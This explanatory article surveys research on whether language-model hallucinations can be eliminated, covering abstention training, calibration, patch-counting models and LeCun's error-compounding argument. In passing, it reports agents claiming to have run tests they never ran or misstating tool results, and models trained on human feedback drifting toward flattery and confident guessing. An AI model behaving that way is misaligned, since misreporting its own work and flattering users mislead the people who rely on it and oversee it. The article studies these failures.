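# Can hallucinations be eliminated by fixing one failure at a time?

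## What is a hallucination, and what would eliminating it mean?

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, presents without suitable qualification. Researchers disagree about whether developers can eliminate hallucinations. Some think they come from many separate dispositions, which are learned tendencies to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of input, such as completing a citation whether or not the model has any record of the source. Developers could then remove them one at a time with patches. Each patch would change the training, the instructions or the weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) to fix one identified kind of hallucination. Other researchers think false statements follow from the way models learn to predict text, and that developers can make them rarer but never eliminate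 them.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. On 9 May 2025 they asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's own doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002 at Carnegie Mellon University. DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. The real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", and Kalai finished it at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. None of the chatbots searched the web. Each title they gave would suit a researcher in Kalai's field, so a reader who does not already know the real one has no reason to prefer one answer over another, or to doubt all three.

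### How a model comes to answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, one tokenizer splits DEEPSEEK into D, EEP, SEE and K. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model processes a huge amount of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This task is called next-token prediction, and the resulting model is called a base model.

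Nothing in the procedure marks a sentence as true or false. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's web post accompanying the paper, states that the model gets only positive examples of fluent language. These are enough for learning spelling, which follows constantly recurring patterns, but not for learning birthdays. Given the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", a base model continues with a date because dates follow such words in ordinary text. If the training text never gave Kalai's birthday, the date is a guess. Kalai and his co-authors use this contrast to derive lower bounds on the error rate of base models.

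Post-training is everything done afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant. In one part, the developer collects good replies to many prompts and trains the model to predict them. In another, the model produces its own replies, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. Either method can encourage or discourage abstention, which means declining to answer, for instance with "I don't know". Scoring discourages abstention if a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, because a blind guess at a birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average and "I don't know" earns nothing.

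Abstaining more often can greatly reduce a model's false statements while barely changing its number of right answers. OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. Its error rate, meaning wrong answers as a share of all questions, was 49 points lower, while its accuracy was only two points lower. Because these are different models, the comparison does not isolate the effect of abstaining, but it does show that models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates.

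### Calibration and discrimination

Abstaining only helps if the model abstains on questions it would get wrong, so it needs a signal of how likely each answer is to be correct. The signal may be a percentage that the model states or a number that researchers compute from its internal probabilities. Two properties of this signal matter, and people often confuse them. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If the signal is perfectly calibrated, 60% of the answers with 60% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones.

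Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, show that a model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still not help tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Over 100 questions, it gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, all with the same confidence. If it abstains when its confidence is below 50%, it still makes all 40 errors, and if the threshold is 70%, it answers nothing and loses the 60 right answers too.

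A second model is also right on 60 questions out of 100. It attaches 90% confidence to 50 of its answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% to the other 50, of which 15 are right. It is calibrated too. But with this model, abstaining below 50% confidence cuts the errors from 40 to 5, while also withholding 15 right answers. Researchers often summarise discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The first model scores 0.5, which is chance, and the second about 0.81.

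So a model with better discrimination loses fewer right answers when it abstains, though even the second model loses some. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To bring its errors down to 5%, they had to discard 52% of its right answers.

### Four kinds of hallucination

The dissertation titles are examples of the most familiar kind of hallucination, in which a model gets facts wrong when answering closed-book (from what it has stored, without search or documents). There are at least three other kinds.

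A model may contradict a source that the user has supplied, or attribute to it something it does not contain. In one test in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), the model is given a document and asked for a value that the document lacks. Kalai and colleagues put errors that contradict the prompt itself in the same category. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word in the question has only one.

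Invented references are a distinct kind of hallucination because the thing described does not exist. The model produces an author, a title, a journal and a year for an article that nobody wrote. The same failure occurs when a model writes code that calls a software library no one has published.

The last kind arises when a model works as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. The model may report that it ran tests when it ran none, or give a result different from the one the tool returned. The relevant fact is in the record of what the model has just done, not in the training text or a document.

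Fixing one of these errors may not fix another, because each arises at a different point. Web search would very probably have found Kalai's dissertation, but Kalai and colleagues point out that it may do nothing for miscounted letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, reliably counts the letters by spelling out the word, yet in the DeepSeek app it placed the dissertation at Harvard. Working step by step recovers a fact implicit in the question but cannot recover a title the model never stored. A program that checks every citation against a library catalogue will catch a nonexistent article but miss a false account of a real article's findings. Comparing an agent's report with the log of its tool calls exposes tests that never ran but does not help with incorrect birthdays.

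Even hallucinations of a single kind, such as two wrong dissertation titles, may need different fixes. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sort wrong answers by repeating the question with different wording, instructions and sampling settings. If any variant produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion: the model has the fact but applies it inconsistently. If none does, and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation. They re-tested 14 published methods on two models and found that methods for correcting errors work far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. The boundary depends partly on how many variants are tried, since one more rewording could always reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion, but never the reverse.

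A general habit of checking claims before asserting them might still help with all four kinds. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces such a habit.

### Does a hedged error count?

Suppose Llama had answered, "I'm not sure, but it may be 'Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games'." The title would be just as wrong, but researchers dispute whether the answer would still be a hallucination.

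Many definitions count an error as a hallucination even if it is hedged. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, include any content that is factually incorrect, contradictory or without a reliable basis, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also sets no condition about confidence. Yona and colleagues instead treat a suitably hedged error as a hypothesis. One OpenAI post uses both approaches, defining hallucination as a confident false answer but labeling the whole SimpleQA error rate as the hallucination rate.

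The field defines hallucination no more consistently. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who replied to their survey, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so. Oddly, Kim and colleagues' own rule classifies a question as uncertainty when the model fails every variant of it and answers "I don't know" to just one, even if the model answered the original wording with an unhedged falsehood.

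Whether hedged errors count affects which model looks better. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with its main subject removed. They scored hedged answers on their content, so a hedged error counted as an error, and found that 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge. Their percentages work out to 102 wrong answers from Gemma 4 31B and 97 from Nemotron 3 Super, out of roughly 235 attempts each, which puts Nemotron slightly ahead. If only unhedged errors count, Gemma is well ahead, with 62 to Nemotron's 80.

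There is a decent case for each rule. A hedge warns readers, who can then check the answer. But the warning is useful only if it appears mainly on wrong answers, and in Sadi and colleagues' data hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of just 0.56. In some uses the warning also comes too late. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark for code, counts a reply as a hallucination if the model points out a problem with the request but writes the code anyway. Such replies made up 4% of hallucinations for the two oldest models and 29% for the three models that hallucinated least, so the choice of rule matters most for the best systems.

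### Four senses of "eliminate"

A claim that hallucinations can or cannot be eliminated may mean any of the following.

- Strict elimination: the model makes no false statement at all.
- Elimination of confident error: the model makes no false statement without suitable qualification.
- Practical elimination: false statements are too rare to matter in a given use.
- Catalogue elimination: no known kind of failure is left unrepaired.

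Eliminating hallucinations entirely is easy if the system doesn't have to be useful. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It gives the chemical symbol for gold, adds 3 and 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything outside its range. It never errs, but it is useless for nearly everything people want from a chatbot. OpenAI's claim that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain, is true in this sense, but it leaves open how many questions such a model would still answer. Any claim to have eliminated hallucinations needs to include that number.

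The hedged version of Llama's answer is compatible with eliminating confident error but not with strict elimination. Hedging alone would not eliminate all confident errors, though, because models have high internal confidence in some of their wrong answers. Yona and colleagues call these errors "honest mistakes", and a model that faithfully reported its own confidence would still state them without hedging.

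Whether hallucinations have been eliminated in practice depends on what a model is used for and which questions it is asked. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, observe that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a false statement about an elevator's weight limit. A model that gets one answer in a thousand wrong may be acceptable for the first use but not the second. The error rate also changes with the questions. OpenAI says that some models come close to 100% accuracy on SimpleQA and so eliminate hallucinations there, but that accuracy stays below 100% on harder tests and in real use.

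If patching one failure at a time succeeded, it would achieve catalogue elimination, meaning that every known kind of hallucination had been repaired. The method works for some flaws. Kalai and colleagues mention the overuse of "Certainly" as an opening word, which a single dedicated test can address because the habit has little effect on other scores. But a developer could repair every kind of hallucination on the list while the model went on producing kinds that nobody had yet recorded. A claim of catalogue elimination could also become false without any change to the model, if a user found a new kind. Catalogue elimination is much weaker than strict elimination, so a proof that some false statements must always remain would not contradict a developer who claimed to have repaired every known kind.

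## Why might hallucinations be trained away one at a time?

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made an especially optimistic case for patching in early 2023, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4. The journalist Craig Smith had told him that ChatGPT credited Smith with awards he had never won. In HackerNoon's *An Interview with Ilya Sutskever, Co-Founder of OpenAI*, Sutskever replies that pretraining gives models the knowledge they need and that the problem is in their outputs. OpenAI was correcting those outputs through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score the model's replies. He saw "quite a high chance" that this would "address hallucinations completely", though he added "let's find out".

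A full argument for that conclusion needs five premises, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Hallucination consists of separate learned dispositions. Errors that respond to different fixes support this, as Kim and colleagues found with semantic illusions and confabulations.
2. Further training can change each disposition. Researchers test this by training models to abstain and comparing their wrong answers before and after.
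3. The model already holds the information that the change needs, above all some internal sign of whether it knows an answer. Studies of calibration and discrimination bear on this.
4. Either the dispositions are few, or repairing one also repairs others like it. Researchers can look for such spread by repairing one failure and measuring the rest.
5. Repairs survive later training. Abstention rates before and after a further round of training show whether they do.

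If all five hold, a developer who keeps finding and repairing failures will eventually run out of them. The repaired model would decline to answer the questions it used to get wrong, but it would have no more knowledge than before.

### Guesses that training rewarded

In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that models state falsehoods for the same reason that students guess in exams. A student who doesn't know who negotiated the purchase of southern Arizona from Mexico could write "John Smith". Alexander puts the chance of being right at about one in 10,000, which is still better than leaving the answer blank. Most students still leave it blank because a wild guess is embarrassing. Embarrassment doesn't deter a model, and over trillions of tokens of training even unlikely guesses are sometimes right. Alexander concludes that training rewards guessing,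 and he explains why models ever refrain from it by pointing to post-training, where companies reduce the rate until they find it acceptable.

On this view, a different reward should produce different behaviour. Alexander also thinks the model has some sign that it is guessing. He reports that when a model hallucinates, researchers find activity in features (internal patterns) that they associate with deception. Friends talked him out of calling hallucinations lies in the post's title, since the model has no better answer to hide.

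Pretraining does penalize wrong guesses, contrary to what Alexander writes about training. The penalty at each point is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose "Smith" follows "Mr." 1% of the time. A model that gives "Smith" a probability of 50% will do worse on average than one that gives it 1%, because it has too little probability left for all the other surnames. So pretraining rewards probabilities that match how often each token occurs. The unhedged guess appears when a program draws a single token from those probabilities. Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training can entrench such guessing by scoring "I don't know" no higher than an error. Alexander's conclusion still holds, because developers choose the rewards used in post-training.

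His argument fits less well with the idea of many separate dispositions, because a single strategy, "always guess", could produce both wrong birthdays and invented citations. If so, one change to the reward might replace thousands of patches.

John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, gave a more mixed account in a 2023 talk, which The Decoder reported. He distinguished wrong guesses from "pattern completion behavior", in which a model fails to express its uncertainty, accepts a false premise in a question or continues a mistake it has already made. He also explained how post-training can teach a model to make things up. Suppose a training example pairs the question "What was the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo?" with the answer "Solo". The example teaches the model to report what it knows if it learned this fact in pretraining, but to answer without knowing if it didn't.

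Yoav Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, points out that the people who write the examples cannot tell these two cases apart, because they do not know what the model has stored. One reader of his post objected that training all the model's weights would add the missing fact. Another noted that in OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, models trained on worked examples hallucinated less than models that had also gone through reinforcement learning. A third replied that this was true only of the largest model. Goldberg had already allowed that a model might memorise the one answer, which does no harm, but he worried about what it learns to do with other questions.

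### How Meta taught Llama 3 to decline

Meta addressed Goldberg's difficulty by first finding out what the model knew and then writing the examples. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) states the principle that post-training should align a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge.

The developers took a passage from the pretraining data and prompted Llama 3 to write a factual question about it. They sampled several answers from Llama 3, then used the model to judge whether each answer was correct by comparing it with the passage. The model also scored how informative each answer was, presumably so that vague or evasive replies would not count as failed attempts. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal, and the developers used the question and refusal as training data.

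Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, demonstrates the idea in *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT* (2025), a lecture for a general audience. He had ChatGPT write questions from one paragraph of an article about the ice hockey goaltender Dominik Hašek, then put them to a small model, Mistral 7B. Asked which team Hašek played for, Mistral answered "Buffalo Sabres" all three times, so it seemed to have learned this fact. Asked how many Stanley Cups he had won, it first answered four and then gave other wrong answers. The correct answer was two. A developer would therefore add that question to the training data with the reply "I'm sorry, I don't know".

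No developer could write such an example for every unknown fact, so the method works only if the model generalises from the examples it gets. Karpathy presumes that the network contains something like a neuron that becomes active when the model is uncertain, but that nothing yet connects this activity to the words "I don't know". The new examples supply the connection. The method depends heavily on this presumption, because without a usable signal the model could only learn which topics or phrasings tend to come with a refusal.

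The procedure also depends on how many answers the developers sample. If they sample three and the model gets a question right half the time, there is a one-in-eight chance that all three answers are wrong, and training then teaches the model to withhold something it half knows. A large sample leads to the opposite mistake. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, sampled 256 answers per question and treated a question as unknown only if all 256 were wrong. A question that a model gets right once in a hundred attempts would then have a 92% chance of counting as known. Meta's account of its procedure gives neither a sample size nor a threshold for "consistently".

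Another weakness is that the judge treats the training passage as the truth. If the passage contains a falsehood and the model repeats it, the judge marks the answer correct. Meta acknowledged that pretraining data is not always right and collected a limited set of labelled examples on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common.

### What has replaced fixed refusals

Researchers have since found a better way to teach models the same thing. Wei and colleagues, several of them at Meta, used a method similar to the Llama 3 procedure as a baseline. Their baseline follows R-Tuning, which finds the questions a model gets wrong and trains it to answer them with "I don't know". *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes R-Tuning as broadly adopted.

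Their own method has no fixed list of unknown questions. The model produces a group of answers to each question and earns 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong one. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If fewer than half of the attempted answers are right, the average is below zero, so declining beats it and becomes more likely. If more than half are right, declining becomes less likely. The method keeps adjusting as the model changes. It also covers questions the model answers correctly only some of the time, which a rule based only on consistent failure misses.

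The table gives average results for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions when the model had no access to documents. The last column is what remains after subtracting the right and wrong answers.

| Further training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fixed "I don't know" labels | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, declining scored as an error | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
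| Reinforcement learning, declining scored 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The model with fixed labels and the model with the three-way reward declined almost equally often, but fixed labels reduced the share of right answers by 12 points, and the three-way reward reduced it by only one. The model with the three-way reward was much better at choosing which questions to decline. Another model, Qwen2.5 7B, gave slightly fewer wrong answers with fixed labels than with the three-way reward (11.3% against 12.9%), but only about half as many right ones (9.8% against 18.6%).

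Llama 3.1 8B, in the first row, belongs to the family that Meta trained with its probing procedure, so its 53.1% error rate was measured after a patch. The questions were hard, and the figures do not show how the model would have done without the procedure, but it clearly still guessed a great deal after the patch.

*KARL* (2026) argues that fixed labels give poorer results because supervised examples teach a model to memorise particular refusal patterns. The model then refuses questions it could answer and handles unfamiliar subjects badly. Developers also have to probe each new model, because knowledge differs between models. Researchers are still developing supervised methods. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026), for example, builds its training examples from the model's internal beliefs to reduce both excessive refusal and hallucination.

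Reinforcement learning can also fail to teach a model when to say "I don't know." Goldberg warned in 2023 that a model that never says it gives the trainer nothing to reward, and that a model that learns to say it may say it too often. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports both problems in agents that answer questions by searching. Supervised training alone left refusal rates at around 10–13%. An agent trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, with a fixed reward of 0.05 for refusing, refused 99.9% of the time. An agent that rarely finds the right answer early in training probably earns more from a small certain reward than from trying.

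*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that moderate rewards for abstaining can substantially reduce wrong answers without badly hurting performance, especially in larger models. *Abstain-R1* (2026) finds that explicit training in abstention improves a model's handling of unanswerable questions more than increasing its size does. So there is strong evidence that training can change how often a model guesses. Getting it to decline the right questions is harder, and depends on how well its internal signals distinguish questions it would get right from those it would get wrong.

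When a model lacks the knowledge to answer a question, it can now search the web instead of declining. ChatGPT did this when Karpathy asked it about Orson Kovats, a name he had made up. When he told it not to use tools, it replied that it knew of no such public figure. Falcon 7B, an older model, had described Kovats as a science fiction writer, a 1950s television character and a minor league baseball player in three successive attempts.

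### How many repairs would it take?

Dispositions are hard to count. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) tests models on three kinds of unanswerable question: those with a false premise, those about an invented concept, and ordinary questions in which something nonexistent replaces one of the nouns. A developer could call these three failures or one. If training on invented concepts also fixes the other two, one repair is enough. So the important count is the number of repairs needed, which depends on how well each repair generalizes to other kinds of question.

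Suppose there are a million types of failure, and the frequency of each is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. The most common type then occurs twice as often as the second and a thousand times as often as the thousandth. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow this pattern, known as Zipf's law, but applying it to hallucinations is an assumption that isn't based on measurements.

If no repair fixes other types too, fixing the k most common types removes a share H(k)/H(1,000,000) of all failures, where H(k) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k. H(1,000) is about 7.49 and H(1,000,000) about 14.39, so the first 1,000 repairs remove 52% of failures. The next 9,000 raise the total to only 68%. Removing 99% would take about 866,000 repairs, and developers might never notice many of the rarer types, since the type at rank 500,000 accounts for about one failure in seven million.

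Different assumptions give very different results:

| Assumption | Removed by 1,000 repairs | Removed by 10,000 repairs |
|---|---|---|
| A million types, no spread | 52% | 68% |
| Each repair cures a family of 100 types with neighbouring ranks | 84% | 100% |
| Each repair cures a family of 100 types with random ranks | 57% | 100% |
| Each repair makes every other type 0.1% rarer | 82% | over 99.99% |
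| Only 10,000 types, no spread | 76% | 100% |
| A million types, frequency falling as 1/rank², no spread | 99.94% | 99.99% |

Patching works well without any spread if the tail is short or thin, as in the last two rows. If the tail is long, the result depends on how each repair affects other types of hallucination. If each repair made every other type 0.1% less common, an effect far too small to notice in an experiment on a single patch, 1,000 repairs would remove 82% of hallucinations instead of 52%. But if each repair made every other type 0.1% more common, the model would hallucinate about 30% more after 1,000 repairs than it did at the start.

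All these figures assume that repairs last. If a developer made 1,000 repairs to each new version of a model, and training the next version undid half of all the repairs in force, the number in force after each round of repairs would level off at 2,000. With a million types and no spread, the developer would never remove more than 57% of failures.

In Wei and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning that scored declining to answer as an error quickly reduced abstention to almost nothing. *KnowRL* (2025) describes a slower version of the same effect. When the researchers penalised refusals, the model at first refused more often, apparently because it also lost points for wrong answers. Later in training, refusals fell sharply and wrong answers rose sharply as the model learned that guessing scored better. Human feedback, the method Sutskever had hoped would work, may cause similar damage.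 *TIAR* (2026) argues that it trains models towards the confident style people prefer, at the expense of accuracy.

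## Does next-token prediction make hallucination unavoidable?

Many machine-learning experts doubt that hallucination can be fixed, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* (2024). They think a model that makes something up is doing what its developers trained it to do, which is to respond to the prompt however it can. If they are right, a patch may suppress one kind of falsehood but will not remove the cause that all kinds share.

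### One process for true and false statements

In December 2023 Karpathy wrote that large language models (LLMs) are "dream machines" and that hallucination is, in some sense, "all LLMs do" (quoted in Willison, 2023). In his description, a prompt starts the dream and the model continues it from a hazy recollection of its training text. He wrote that the result is usually useful, and that people call it a hallucination only when it turns out to be false.

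A model answers a question about Albert Einstein's birthday the same way it answers one about Adam Kalai's. It has no separate procedure for stating facts, but it will probably get Einstein's right because many documents give the date.

Three researchers at the University of Glasgow, Hicks, Humphries and Slater, drew the harsher conclusion in 2024 that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt meant speech produced without regard for whether it is true, unlike a lie, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it. The researchers argue that ChatGPT either has no intentions, and so cannot intend to convey truths, or has intentions that come from a design aimed at producing humanlike text. They call indifference to truth alone "soft" bullshit. They argue more tentatively that ChatGPT may also produce "hard" bullshit, which involves an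 intention to mislead people about what the speaker is up to. The word "bullshit" covers ChatGPT's true answers as well as its false ones. They reject the word "hallucination" partly because it suggests that something unusual happens when the model is wrong.

The fact that one process produces both true and false answers does not determine how often the answers are false. A thermometer has no regard for truth either, and it can be accurate to a tenth of a degree. The two OpenAI models compared on SimpleQA both generate text token by token, yet one had almost three times the error rate of the other. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit* objects that the Glasgow thesis misunderstands both the technology and Frankfurt, whose project was moral, but settling whether "bullshit" is the right word would not establish the error rate.

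Next-token prediction also gives a model an indirect signal of truth. Hicks, Humphries and Slater themselves acknowledge that true sentences will be more likely than false ones if people are more accurate than chance. The signal is strong for a fact that thousands of documents repeat, absent for a birthday that no document records, and misleading for a popular misconception. According to Kalai and colleagues, a base model that perfectly matched the distribution of error-free training text would make no errors. Such a model would need a prohibitive amount of training data, so real models have to fill gaps.

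Scientific American gives two related reasons for pessimism. Dilek Hakkani-Tür, a computer scientist, says that models always produce an answer, even on topics missing from their training data. Amr Awadallah, whose company Vectara tracks hallucination rates, says that models train on far more text than they can store and fill the gaps by making things up. Both points explain why a model will lack information about many things, but a model that always produces text can still produce "I don't know" instead of a claim.

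Karpathy did not think the problem was unfixable. He distinguished the language model from the assistant a company builds around it. Neowin's *Bug or a feature?* reports his view that assistants do have a hallucination problem and that "we should fix" it. People who quote only the first half of his remark misrepresent a description of language models as a prediction about products.

### Imitating a lawyer who knows the law

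In 2023 a federal judge fined a New York law firm $5,000 after a lawyer used ChatGPT to draft a brief that cited more than six nonexistent cases. *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025) attributes such inventions to imitation. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of the dangers of advanced AI.

Lawyers cite real cases in their briefs, such as Jones v. Parmley, 465 F.3d 46 (2d Cir. 2006), and do not stop halfway to apologise for not knowing the case law. Pretraining therefore makes a model likely to produce a citation where a brief needs one, and very unlikely to produce an apology. A model that has not stored the right case can still predict the form of a citation: two names joined by "v.", a volume number, "F.3d", a page, a court and a year. The result is something like "Carson v. Haddonfield, 115 F.3d 64 (8th Cir. 2005)",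 which the website made up as an example.

Asking the model to admit ignorance may not help. According to the website, the model then imitates a lawyer who is willing to say "I don't know" but never has to, because the lawyer knows the precedents. Kalai and colleagues saw a similar failure when they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to give the date if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

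A different prompt can make an admission of ignorance the more likely continuation. The base version of Llama 3 names Sergei Ivanov when asked who will be president of Russia in 2080. If the prompt presents the answers as the output of a system that does not hallucinate, the same model says it doesn't know, but still answers the question for 2018. Even with this prompt, it sometimes names a president for 2080.

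The weights are the same with both prompts, so next-token prediction does not always favour an invented answer. But 2080 is an easy case, because all of the model's training text dates from decades earlier and nobody could know the answer. Kalai's birthday is harder because some people do know it, so the model has to distinguish birthdays it has learned from those it hasn't. The demonstration shows that a base model can decline appropriately, but it includes no failure rate, so we can't tell how reliably the model does so.

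Post-training changes what the model is rewarded for, which is the best reply to the argument from imitation. When Meta trained Llama 3 on written refusals, the model still learned to predict the next token, but from text that continued with "I don't know". Reinforcement learning departs further from imitation because it gives the model no text to copy.

According to the website, such training could fix hallucinations in theory, but in practice, training models to satisfy users has made them flatter people without stopping the hallucinations. That is a reasonable complaint about rewards based on what people like, but rewards based on whether answers are true have done better. Wei and colleagues' three-way reward, for example, cut one model's wrong answers by more than half. They tested it on direct questions, though, and a model that has learned to decline those may not hold back in the same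 way when writing a brief, where each citation is a small part of a long document.

The website does not predict that hallucinations will last. It leaves open whether making models much more reliable would take one clever trick or an invention as disruptive as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a mathematical argument against language models at a New York University seminar in September 2025. Language models are autoregressive, meaning they choose each token based on all the tokens before it, including those they produced. PPC Land reports that LeCun called such models "doomed".

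Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Each token avoids this with probability 1 − e. If errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is therefore correct with probability

(1 − e)^n

For e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. For 5,000 tokens it is 0.7%. Halving e raises it to 61% for 1,000 tokens, but it falls back to 37% for 2,000 tokens. In his slides, LeCun calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". The Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces a thread in which he accepts that training can make e smaller but denies that this can "eliminate the problem entirely".

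The formula describes the most familiar hallucinations poorly. Suppose a model answers hard factual questions in ten tokens each and gets a quarter of them right. To match this result, e would have to be about 13%. The formula would then put the chance of a correct 1,000-token answer at about one in 10^60, yet models do write correct answers of that length. A model usually gets a birthday wrong because it lacks that one fact, and it would still get it wrong if the answer were a single token long.

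Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three assumptions behind the formula: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun states the independence assumption in his slides. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

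#### Independence

Whether errors are independent matters less than how the error rate changes over the course of an answer. Let q_t be the probability of an error at token t, given that there has been none so far. The chance of an answer with no errors is (1 − q_1)(1 − q_2)…(1 − q_n), whether or not the errors are independent. If q_t never falls below 0.001, a 1,000-token answer has at most a 37% chance of being error-free, which is the figure LeCun's formula gives for a constant error rate of 0.001. But if q_t falls quickly enough, the chance levels off above zero as the answer gets longer. For example, if q_t is 0.1 divided by t², the chance never drops below 84%.

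Errors can also make later errors more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) models this by assuming that mistakes left in the text raise the failure rate of every later step. If the basic failure rate is constant, the rate at step t is about (1 + c)^(t − 1) times the rate at the first step, where c measures the effect of earlier errors. With c = 0.001, the rate is 2.7 times as high by step 1,000. The paper offers this as a rough intuition and does not fit it to data. The effect makes bad answers worse and recovery harder, but it begins only after the first mistake, so it cannot change the chance that an answer contains no mistakes.

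#### A constant error rate

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the assumption of a constant e. They cite measurements in which only about 9% of tokens depend strongly on distant parts of the text. These "key tokens" include factual claims, logical operators and changes of topic. The others follow mostly from grammar and nearby words, and become easier to predict as the text goes on. With k key tokens, the chance of a correct answer is roughly

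(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and other tokens.

Concentrating errors in a few tokens does not by itself slow the decline. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens, with an error rate of 1% for those and 0.001% for the rest. It is free of error 40% of the time, and LeCun's formula gives the same figure if e is set to the average error rate. The difference appears in longer answers, and depends on how the number of key tokens grows:

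| Growth in key tokens | 1,000-token answer correct | 10,000-token answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 40% | 0.01% |
| With the square root of length | 40% | 5% |
| None beyond 90 | 40% | 37% |

Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than length, and may stop growing. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that key tokens are rare. If 9% of tokens are key tokens at every length, their number grows in proportion to length and accuracy still declines exponentially. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

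In a follow-up, *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) re-examine studies in which accuracy fell steeply on long tasks. They conclude that the drop depended mainly on features such as the number of facts or linked steps in the task, rather than on the number of tokens. They accept that reliability remains hard to achieve when longer tasks require more difficult decisions. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) also offers a more specific explanation than length. It proposes that models go wrong on tasks with many similar tokens because their attention, the mechanism that picks out relevant earlier tokens, is not precise enough. Observed error rates agreed with the paper's formula in several cases, including some where the model had been given an explicit algorithm.

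#### Recovery

*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still argues that a model cannot roll back an early mistake, which may then spread through the rest of its reasoning. An ordinary language model cannot delete a token, but it can write a correction afterwards, and Arbuzov and colleagues describe such corrections as routine.

Miranda proposes an alternative to LeCun's formula in which a model can go off track and return. Suppose that at each token, a model that is on track has a 0.001 probability of going off, and one that is off track has a 0.01 probability of returning. The chance that it is on track is then about 91% after both 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, compared with 37% and 0.005% under LeCun's formula. Miranda suggests testing which formula better fits real systems that use a program to check their work, but reports no results.

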